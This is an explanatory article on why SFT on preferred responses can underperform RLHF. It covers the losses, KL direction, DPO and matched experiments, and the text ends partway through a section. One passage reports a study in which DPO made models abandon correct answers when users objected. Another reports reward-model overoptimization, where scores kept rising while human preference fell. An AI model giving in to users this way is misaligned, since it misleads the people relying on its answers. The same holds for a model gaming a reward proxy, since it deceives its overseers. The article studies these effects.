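# Why supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses can underperform reinforcement learning from human feedback

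## What are supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses and RLHF?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training a language model to give the responses people want. In SFT, developers collect good responses and train the model to make those responses more likely. In RLHF, they collect judgments about which of two responses is better, train a second model to score responses the way the judges would, and train the language model to write responses that score well. Developers can run both methods on the same judgments, and in many experiments RLHF produces the better model, though researchers disagree about why.

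Both methods come after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large collection of text. A pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. The stages that turn such a model into an assistant are called post-training, and Lambert lists three. SFT teaches format and basic instruction-following. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, works on style and on qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks where a program can check the answer.

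Intuitively, imitation might not be enough because a model that faithfully copies a body of text also copies its mistakes, in the same proportions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should learn that the misconception exists, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. The example fits raw internet text better than it fits SFT on preferred responses, where judges have already discarded the worse half of the data. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) draws a different contrast, in which SFT replicates behavior that people like without modeling what they like about it, whereas RLHF tries to recover the objective behind their choices and then optimizes it.

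### One preference record, two methods

The training data consists of preference records, each containing a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (w for "win") and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for "lose"). In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor's e-mail about a late assignment. The preferred response recommends a polite acknowledgment with a reasonable explanation, and drafts a short apology that proposes a new deadline. The rejected response tells the student to blame a busy schedule and adds that "Professors have to deal with it."

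Usually a language model writes both responses, and a person only chooses between them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labelers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs.

Preferred-response fine-tuning uses the prompt and the polite reply, and ignores the curt one. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. In this literature a model seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses, goes by the name of a policy. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The SFT loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability:

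$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

At each position in the polite reply, training raises the probability of the token that comes next. The model doesn't generate any text during this process.

Suppose only three replies to the student are possible: the polite one, the curt one, and a rambling one that no labeler has judged. The model initially gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The SFT loss on this record is then $-\ln 0.30 \approx 1.20$, and a training step lowers it by raising the polite reply's probability. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, both of the other replies become less likely if all three probabilities can move freely. The loss doesn't use the labeler's judgment against the curt reply, which becomes less likely only because it is not the polite one.

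RLHF begins by using the whole record. It assumes that a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number, measures how good each response is, and that people tend to choose the response with the higher reward without always doing so. (The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so some allowance for noise is necessary.) The standard way to express this is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

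$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Zeng and colleagues show that this formula follows exactly if a judge perceives each response's reward plus a random error, drawn from a roughly bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel, and picks whichever response looks higher. The reward difference is then the log odds of preference. If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time, and if their rewards differ by 2, the better one wins about 88% of the time.

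The reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers typically build it from the SFT model by replacing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a score. Its loss is the negative log probability of the choices people really made:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

For the student's record, a reward model that scores both replies equally has a loss of 0.69. One that gives the polite reply +1 and the curt reply −1 has a loss of 0.13. Adding the same constant to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The trained reward model can also score a reply that no labeler has seen, such as the rambling one, by generalizing from other comparisons. We'll assume it gives the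 rambling reply a 0.

Next, in the reinforcement learning phase, the policy writes new replies to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. In REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, replies that score above their batch's average become more likely and those that score below it become less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, can take several update steps on each batch and limits how far they move the policy. The polite and curt replies from the record don't need to appear in this phase, because the policy learns from the scores of the reward model, which those replies have already influenced.

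The quantity that RLHF maximizes is the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which preference training starts, typically an SFT model. The positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions $a$ and $b$,

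$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_y a(y) \log \frac{a(y)}{b(y)}$$

This is how much more likely a response is under $a$ than under $b$, on a log scale, averaged over responses drawn from $a$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The penalty does two jobs. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate. It also prevents a collapse that would happen even with perfect scores: with no penalty, the best policy gives nothing but the single highest-scoring response, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain. With the penalty, the best policy has a simple formula:

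$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

In words: take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything adds up to one. For the three replies to the student, this gives:

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
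|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.30 | +1 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Curt | 0.50 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Rambling | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

A smaller $\beta$ moves the optimal policy toward the highest-scoring response, and a very large $\beta$ keeps it close to the reference model. Because the formula multiplies reference probabilities, a response that the reference model almost never gives needs a very high reward to become common.

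*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this optimum as a generalized form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The same formula holds when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness. The paper also notes that PPO and related algorithms optimize substitutes that only approximate this objective. Developers cannot compute the optimum and sample from it directly, because $Z(x)$ requires a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible for real text. The formula describes the target of RLHF, and a given training run may stop well short of it.

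### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence is asymmetric, so $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,a)$ generally differ. Much of the argument about SFT and RLHF depends on which of them a method minimizes. When a policy is learning to match a target distribution, the forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{policy})$, an average over the target's responses, and the reverse KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{target})$, an average over the policy's responses.

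Take a prompt with two equally good answers, so that the target gives each a probability of 0.5. The policy has mostly settled on one of them, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms:

$$\text{forward} = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

$$\text{reverse} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

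The gap widens as the policy gives the other answer less probability. When the policy's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the forward KL has tripled to 1.61, while the reverse KL is only 0.64. As the smaller probability approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the target is instead 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy spreads itself evenly, the reverse KL is the larger of the two, at 0.51 versus 0.37. Forward KL is therefore called "mode-covering", because it heavily penalizes missing anything the target does. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking", because it heavily penalizes doing what the target rarely does and penalizes omissions only mildly.

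SFT minimizes the forward KL. Write $\pi_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution that the training responses come from, and split the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training cannot change the first term, which does not involve $\theta$, and what remains is the SFT loss.

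RLHF minimizes the reverse KL to the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Put the reward inside the logarithm and use the formula for $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big) - \log \pi\big] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Since $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the policy, maximizing the left side means minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Korbak and colleagues set out this equivalence for language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a distribution too complicated to compute.

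RLHF involves two reverse-direction divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty measures the policy's divergence from the reference model, while the whole objective is equivalent to a divergence from $\pi^*$. Zeng and colleagues at one point call the penalty's formula "forward", but they also use that word for the SFT objective, where the policy is on the other side of the divergence. The targets also differ, since preferred-response fine-tuning targets the distribution of winning responses and RLHF targets the reference model reweighted by reward. Calling the difference "forward against reverse" assumes that these targets are the same.

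A third method will come up repeatedly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts by solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward: $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the incomputable $Z$ cancels, and the policy itself can take the reward model's place in the loss:

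$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $s_\theta(y)$ is the reward that the policy implies for a response, without the part that cancels. Like SFT, DPO trains on the fixed records and needs no separate reward model or new samples, but it also uses the curt reply. Each step pushes the policy toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one, and pushes harder when the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

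### Three comparisons that share a name

"SFT versus RLHF" can refer to at least three experiments, and a result from one does not automatically carry over to the others.

One type of experiment compares SFT on human demonstrations with RLHF that starts from the resulting model, as in InstructGPT, the standard example. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the SFT training set had about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked model outputs for the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's dataset, and reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The RLHF model therefore got all the SFT model's training, plus a second, larger set of human judgments and another round of training. If it does better, that supports using the whole recipe, but the extra data could account for much of the gain. Zeng and colleagues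 note that demonstrations typically cost more to collect than preferences, so standard practice uses both.

Another experiment gives both methods the same comparisons. The supervised method trains on the winning responses, while RLHF fits a reward model to the full pairs and optimizes against it. Rafailov and colleagues call the supervised method "Preferred-FT"; Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call it "Pref-FT" in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*; and Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) call it "Binary FeedME" in *AlpacaFarm*, a test bed for methods that learn from feedback. Dubois and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 demonstrations. They then sampled pairs of responses from it for another 10,000 instructions and had either people or a simulated panel of annotators choose between them. The comparison is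 clean because every method started from the same fine-tuned model and the same choices.

Even so, the match is not perfect. PPO in AlpacaFarm could also draw on 20,000 additional unlabeled instructions, which Binary FeedME could not use. In the dialogue experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, the supervised method was both a baseline for DPO and its starting point. No suitable SFT model existed for that task, so they fine-tuned a general language model on the preferred responses and then trained it with DPO.

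The remaining experiment compares two methods that both use the reward model. In the first, which Dubois and colleagues call expert iteration, the model generates $n$ responses to each new instruction, the reward model selects the best one (best-of-n sampling), and the model is then trained on the selected responses with ordinary SFT. The second, PPO, uses the same reward model to train the same starting policy. Expert iteration still uses the SFT loss, but its training text comes from the model itself and is filtered by a reward model that was trained on rejected responses as well as preferred ones. If expert iteration did as well as PPO, that would not show that imitating the preferred responses in a fixed dataset is enough.

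What follows mainly compares SFT on preferred responses with RLHF on the same preference data. This is the most puzzling of the three comparisons, because the reward model learns from the same records that SFT uses, and no human looks at the new responses that the policy generates during reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues call it surprising that methods with a reward model and fresh samples should do better under these conditions.

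The explanation to be tested comes from their paper and from *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). According to both, the two methods would in theory reach the same optimal policy, but only with full data coverage (training data that contain every response that matters) and infinite computation. Xiao and colleagues argue that because neither is available in practice, the forward KL of SFT spreads probability over all the responses in the data and overestimates the long tail of many individually rare responses, whereas the reverse KL of RLHF concentrates probability on high-reward responses.

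## How do the two compare in measured results?

Judges usually prefer the output of RLHF models to that of SFT models, often by a wide margin. But most published margins come from comparing a model before and after RLHF, and only a few experiments train SFT and RLHF on the same preference data. In two of those experiments, both from 2023 and on models with at most 7 billion parameters, SFT did not clearly improve the starting model.

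### Demonstrations, then RLHF

The best-known results come from InstructGPT and the earlier OpenAI summarization project whose method it followed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on about 120,000 Reddit posts, each paired with the short summary its author had labeled "TL;DR". Hired labelers then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers used these choices for RLHF with PPO. They evaluated each model by how often labelers preferred its summary to the one by the post's author. The RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. With 6.7 billion parameters, RLHF reached about 70%.

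A perfect imitator of the posts' authors would win about half the time against their summaries, since its own would be as good on average. The SFT model won 43% of the time, so perfect imitation would have closed only 7 of the 18 points between it and the small RLHF model. Ratings on a seven-point scale showed a similar pattern, with labelers giving the top score to 23% of the authors' summaries, 20% of the 6.7B SFT model's and 45% of the 6.7B RLHF model's.

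The researchers generated all of these summaries at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. This complicates the comparison because it can make a model better or worse than the average of the text it imitates. It also matters for the long-tail explanation, because the gap was still wide even though a model at temperature 0 never draws an unlikely token.

The comparison doesn't hold human effort or compute constant. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have spent similar labeler time writing good demonstrations for SFT, which they considered prohibitively expensive. The reinforcement learning run for the 6.7B model also took about 320 GPU-days.

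Ouyang and colleagues tested general instructions instead of summaries, again with human judges. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model's about 73% of the time. (The better-known figure of 85% is for InstructGPT against GPT-3, which had no such fine-tuning.) Labelers who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences, so the model had not just learned its own trainers' tastes.

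In the same experiment, GPT-3 models fine-tuned on T0 and FLAN, two large public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, beat the SFT model 27% and 30% of the time, respectively. Replacing one SFT dataset with another therefore changed the outcome about as much as adding RLHF did.

The gap can also be much smaller. Rafailov and colleagues ran a human evaluation on the Reddit task with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. The SFT model's summaries beat the PPO model's 43% of the time. With only 122 responses, that is within sampling error of an even split.

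### The same preferences for both methods

Dubois and colleagues ran the fullest matched comparison, on LLaMA 7B. They measured how often a judge preferred a model's response to that of Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO, on 805 instructions. They ran most of the experiments twice, once with AI annotators supplying both the training preferences and the final judgments, and once with crowdworkers doing both. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

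| Method | What it adds to the starting SFT model | Win rate, simulated (%) | Win rate, human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | Nothing | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | SFT on the preferred responses | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Binary reward conditioning | SFT on both responses, each marked as good or bad | 32.4 | – |
| Expert iteration | SFT on new responses that the reward model selected | 41.9 | 45.7 |
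| Best-of-1024 | No training; the reward model picks from 1,024 responses | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| DPO | A contrast between preferred and rejected responses | 46.8 | – |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning against the reward model | 46.8 | 55.1 |

SFT on the preferred responses produced no gain over the starting model in simulation, and with human feedback it finished 6 points below that model. PPO used the same preference choices and finished 10 points ahead of SFT in simulation and 17 points ahead with human feedback. A plausible reason SFT didn't improve the model is that the preferred responses were sampled from that same model, so it had little to learn by imitating them.

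The results for expert iteration split this gap in two. Expert iteration uses the same loss as Binary FeedME, and hence the same forward KL, but trains on different text. That change alone added 5 points in simulation and 8 with human feedback. Switching from expert iteration to PPO, with the same reward model, added another 5 and 9. So roughly half of the gap appeared without any change in the direction of the KL divergence. The direction might explain the other half, but PPO also differs from expert iteration in that it keeps drawing new samples as the policy changes and lowers the probability of responses that score badly.

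Best-of-1024 beat every supervised method without any further training of the policy, so much of the useful information must already be in the reward model. Binary reward conditioning did worse than the starting model even though its training set included the rejected responses, so evidently it also matters how the loss uses them.

PPO doesn't always outperform SFT. When Dubois and colleagues had people judge the models' outputs, a PPO model trained on simulated preferences won 43% of the time, slightly less than the SFT model's 44%. The simulated annotators were made inconsistent to mimic the noise in human feedback, with a quarter of their choices flipped at random. A PPO model trained on preferences from a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator won 50% of the time, and one trained on human preferences won 55%.

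Rafailov and colleagues ran a second matched comparison, on the Reddit summarization task. They started every method from the same GPT-J SFT model and had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries with human-written ones. PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 61%. They found that fine-tuning on the preferred summaries "does not improve significantly over the SFT model".

They also attempted the comparison for dialogue, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. However, they could not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model for this dataset beat Pythia-2.8B, an open model with no preference training. As a rough substitute for PPO, they used best-of-128 sampling from the supervised model, and DPO did about as well or better. The dialogue results therefore provide evidence about DPO and best-of-n sampling, but little about PPO.

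Tajwar and colleagues report the same general pattern, with an advantage for methods that draw fresh samples or push down rejected responses.

### DPO in place of RLHF

Many later papers leave out PPO and compare SFT only with DPO and its relatives. For example, Xiao and colleagues, who proposed the forward-KL explanation, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses, trained the result further with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare the two models. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model 71.2% of the time on the Reddit summaries and 69.3% on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues.

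Xiao and colleagues also trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons, and tested them on standard benchmarks. DPO lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 28.1 to 21.8 for Mistral-7B and from 46.3 to 38.7 for Llama-3-8B, but raised both models' scores on ARC, a set of science questions, by 3 to 4 points. Preference training does not always lower math scores, since several other loss functions in the same table raised Mistral's GSM8K score, one of them to 36.6. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to a known property of DPO, which is that training can lower the probability of the preferred responses as long as it lowers that of the rejected ones more.

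These numbers don't compare SFT with RLHF, because the paper has no PPO baseline. DPO and PPO share an optimum in theory but gave different results in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, so we can't simply use results for one in place of the other. Also, as in many such tables, the row labeled "SFT" in the benchmark table is the checkpoint from which all the other methods started. Comparing against it can show whether preference training improves a model, but not whether the same responses would have been more useful as SFT data. Testing that requires a control model that continues SFT on the preferred responses, like Binary FeedME.

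Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied why models abandon correct answers when users object. They gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer, followed by one of eleven objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the share of answers that flipped from right to wrong rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. As a control, the researchers replaced DPO with further SFT on its preferred responses, and the share rose less than half as much as it had with DPO. Six other losses that contrast preferred with rejected responses had at least as large an effect as DPO.

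The cause is how the developers made the preference pairs, which involved no human choosing between responses. In half of the data, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every preferred response and a very small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected response, on the assumption that the larger model's would be better. The larger model also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. DPO trains a policy toward whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones, including this habit, although Blank and colleagues found no example of it in the data. DPO on this half of the data alone raised the rate of giving in to 35%. When the labels were reversed, the rate dropped to 0.6%.

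With the same prompts and preferred responses, the contrastive losses changed the model much more than SFT did. That helps when the difference between the preferred and rejected responses is what the developers want the model to learn, but here it made the model worse. DPO doesn't always have this side effect. In the official checkpoints of another open model, Tülu 3 8B, the DPO stage slightly reduced the flipping.

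### Scores after each stage of training

Developers of open models now publish scores after each stage of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports these scores for two reasoning models trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developers later extended the reinforcement learning stage for the larger model from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RL | 32B: longer RL |
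|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |

DPO and reinforcement learning both improved most of these scores, but in the 32B model they had nearly opposite effects on chat and on following precise instructions (IFEval). DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points and lowered the IFEval score by 3.3. Reinforcement learning then raised IFEval and lowered chat, and by the end of the longer run the chat score had returned to exactly its post-SFT level. Repeated runs of these two benchmarks typically differ by only about a point, so noise is unlikely to explain these changes. According to *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning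 brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

The table does not compare SFT with RLHF, because neither of the two later stages is RLHF, and the SFT columns are again starting points. The same limits apply to *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes models with the same sequence of stages. Reinforcement learning improved the 8B model's scores on MATH, GSM8K and IFEval, but the developers had also picked the final checkpoint for its performance on MATH and IFEval, so some of the gain on those two benchmarks may come from the selection.

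Scores by stage can also make SFT look like the most important stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports how the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B performed on a 400-item recall test. The pretrained model failed on 194 items. It failed on 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO, and 48 after reinforcement learning. The paper calls such contrasts observational and says they do not isolate the effect of any one training objective. The stages use different data, and the easy gains are available to whichever stage comes first. In their survey of both methods, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues write that a systematic comparison of the two stages is still missing.

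OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses SFT followed by reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to handle unsafe requests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it outperformed earlier methods, but a result for both stages together doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) examines SFT and reinforcement learning separately. SFT on public sets of safety examples could lower a reasoning model's science and mathematics scores, depending on the quality of the set. Reinforcement learning made models safer across many types of risk. But the SFT models learned from reasoning text prepared by others, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own output, so the difference in results could be due to the training text as easily as the training method.

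### What else changes along with the method

Even in a matched comparison, RLHF usually involves more training. In AlpacaFarm, PPO made ten passes over its additional instructions and generated about 200,000 responses, 20 times as many as Binary FeedME trained on. The extra training probably explains little of PPO's advantage, because the best PPO model in simulation came from step 40 of 390, when it had generated only about 20,000 responses. Most methods also took less than two hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. More supervised data of the same kind was no substitute for PPO. When Dubois and colleagues trained an SFT model on 52,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000, its win rate was 2.5 points higher with simulated judges and 3.6 points lower with human judges.

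A less obvious confound is how far each method moves the policy. If Binary FeedME perfectly imitated AlpacaFarm's preferred responses, each the better of two samples, it would only reproduce best-of-2 sampling, and a little less than that because the judges make mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues give a formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the model that generates the samples:

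$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the SFT model is 0.19 for $n = 2$ and 5.9 for $n = 1024$. The final PPO policies had divergences of 14 and 18. PPO tends to move further than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same reward, so these numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, comparing SFT on winning responses with PPO partly means comparing a small step toward higher reward with a large one.

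One remedy is to compare methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues did this in a small experiment in which GPT-2 had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They plotted reward against KL divergence for 22 training runs with various methods and settings, including SFT on preferred responses. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. This design is hard to use for ordinary conversation, where it would be most valuable, because the true reward is unknown.

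Optimizing further against a reward model doesn't always improve responses. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers liked the results better at first and then less and less, even as the reward model's scores continued to rise. Dubois and colleagues saw the same reversal with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. A published PPO score therefore depends on when the developers stopped training and how carefully they tuned the penalty. The public PPO model that couldn't beat Pythia-2.8B is an example of how poor the result can be. SFT on a fixed set of responses leaves less to tune, so comparing a carefully tuned PPO run with a routine SFT run can exaggerate the difference between the methods, and using a poor PPO run can hide it.

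Length is the confound with the most evidence. Judges tend to prefer longer responses, and RLHF makes responses longer. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers chose the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and simulated judges did so 64% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose responses with lists 69% of the time. The starting SFT model's responses averaged 278 characters. Picking the best of 16 raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637 (the paper labels the PPO figure "tokens", but the models could write at most 300 tokens). When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list and explained each cause.

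An odd result in the same study shows how strong this effect can be. Human judges gave the 7B PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55% to 53%. Dubois and colleagues think the likely reason is that they had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. On a similar test with AI judges and no length limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to control for length by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the labelers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. They then used it to estimate the preference at equal lengths. This removed about a third of the gap between SFT and RLHF at 6.7 billion parameters. Some of that third may reflect real quality, because a longer summary has room for more of the post's content, and labelers rated the RLHF summaries especially highly for coverage.

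AI judges can add their own bias. In the GPT-J evaluation, people preferred the SFT model to PPO 43% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 27% of the time when the prompt simply asked for the better summary. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When they also asked it which summary was more concise, it preferred SFT 32% of the time. The win rates of about 70% that Xiao and colleagues report for DPO also come from a GPT-4 judge, without a human check.

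## Would they agree with full data and unlimited compute?

SFT on the winners and RLHF would usually not agree, even with unlimited data and compute. Each would reach its own target, and the targets differ in the usual setup, where the reference model writes both responses in every pair. Xiao and colleagues derived the claim that the two would agree, but a substitution partway through their derivation changes the answer.

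With full data and unlimited compute, whether supervised fine-tuning and RLHF agree depends on whether they have the same target distribution. A KL divergence in either direction is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So if both methods have the same target and the model can represent it, perfect training leads both to that target, whichever direction they use.

### How the derivation works

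Xiao and colleagues begin with a policy of this form:

$$\pi_\phi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\phi(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x, y)\big)$$

This is an energy-based model, in which a network gives every response a score, and dividing each score by the total of all the scores gives the response's probability. It has the same form as the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1$, except that the reward is a trainable network.

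They then train this policy by imitation. Let $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ be the distribution of preferred responses. Minimizing the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}}\,\|\,\pi_\phi)$, and dropping the terms that do not involve $\phi$ gives

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)}\Big[-r_\phi(x, y_w) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x, y)}\Big]$$

The first term raises the score of the preferred response. The second, $\log Z_\phi$, stops the network from simply raising every score. Computing it requires summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible.

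To get around this, Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model, in each record, with a distribution that gives probability ½ to the chosen response and ½ to the rejected one. The sum now has only two terms:

$$-r_\phi(y_w) + \log\!\big(\tfrac12 e^{r_\phi(y_w)} + \tfrac12 e^{r_\phi(y_l)}\big) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w) - r_\phi(y_l)\big) - \log 2$$

Apart from the constant, this is the standard reward-model loss. Training a reward model therefore looks like training a policy to imitate the chosen responses under forward KL, though sampling from that policy would take too much compute.

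The reinforcement learning phase then turns that policy into an ordinary language model. Xiao and colleagues describe it as distillation, or training one model to reproduce another, with the reverse KL as the loss. Their Proposition 4.1 puts the two phases together for $\beta = 1$:

$$\min_{\pi_\theta} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\phi^* = \arg\min_{\pi_\phi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}}\,\|\,\pi_\phi)$$

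If both fits are perfect, $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_\phi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ are all equal. SFT minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so perfect SFT also ends at $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$. Xiao and colleagues therefore claim that the two methods would share an optimum with unlimited data and compute.

### What perfect SFT on the winners would learn

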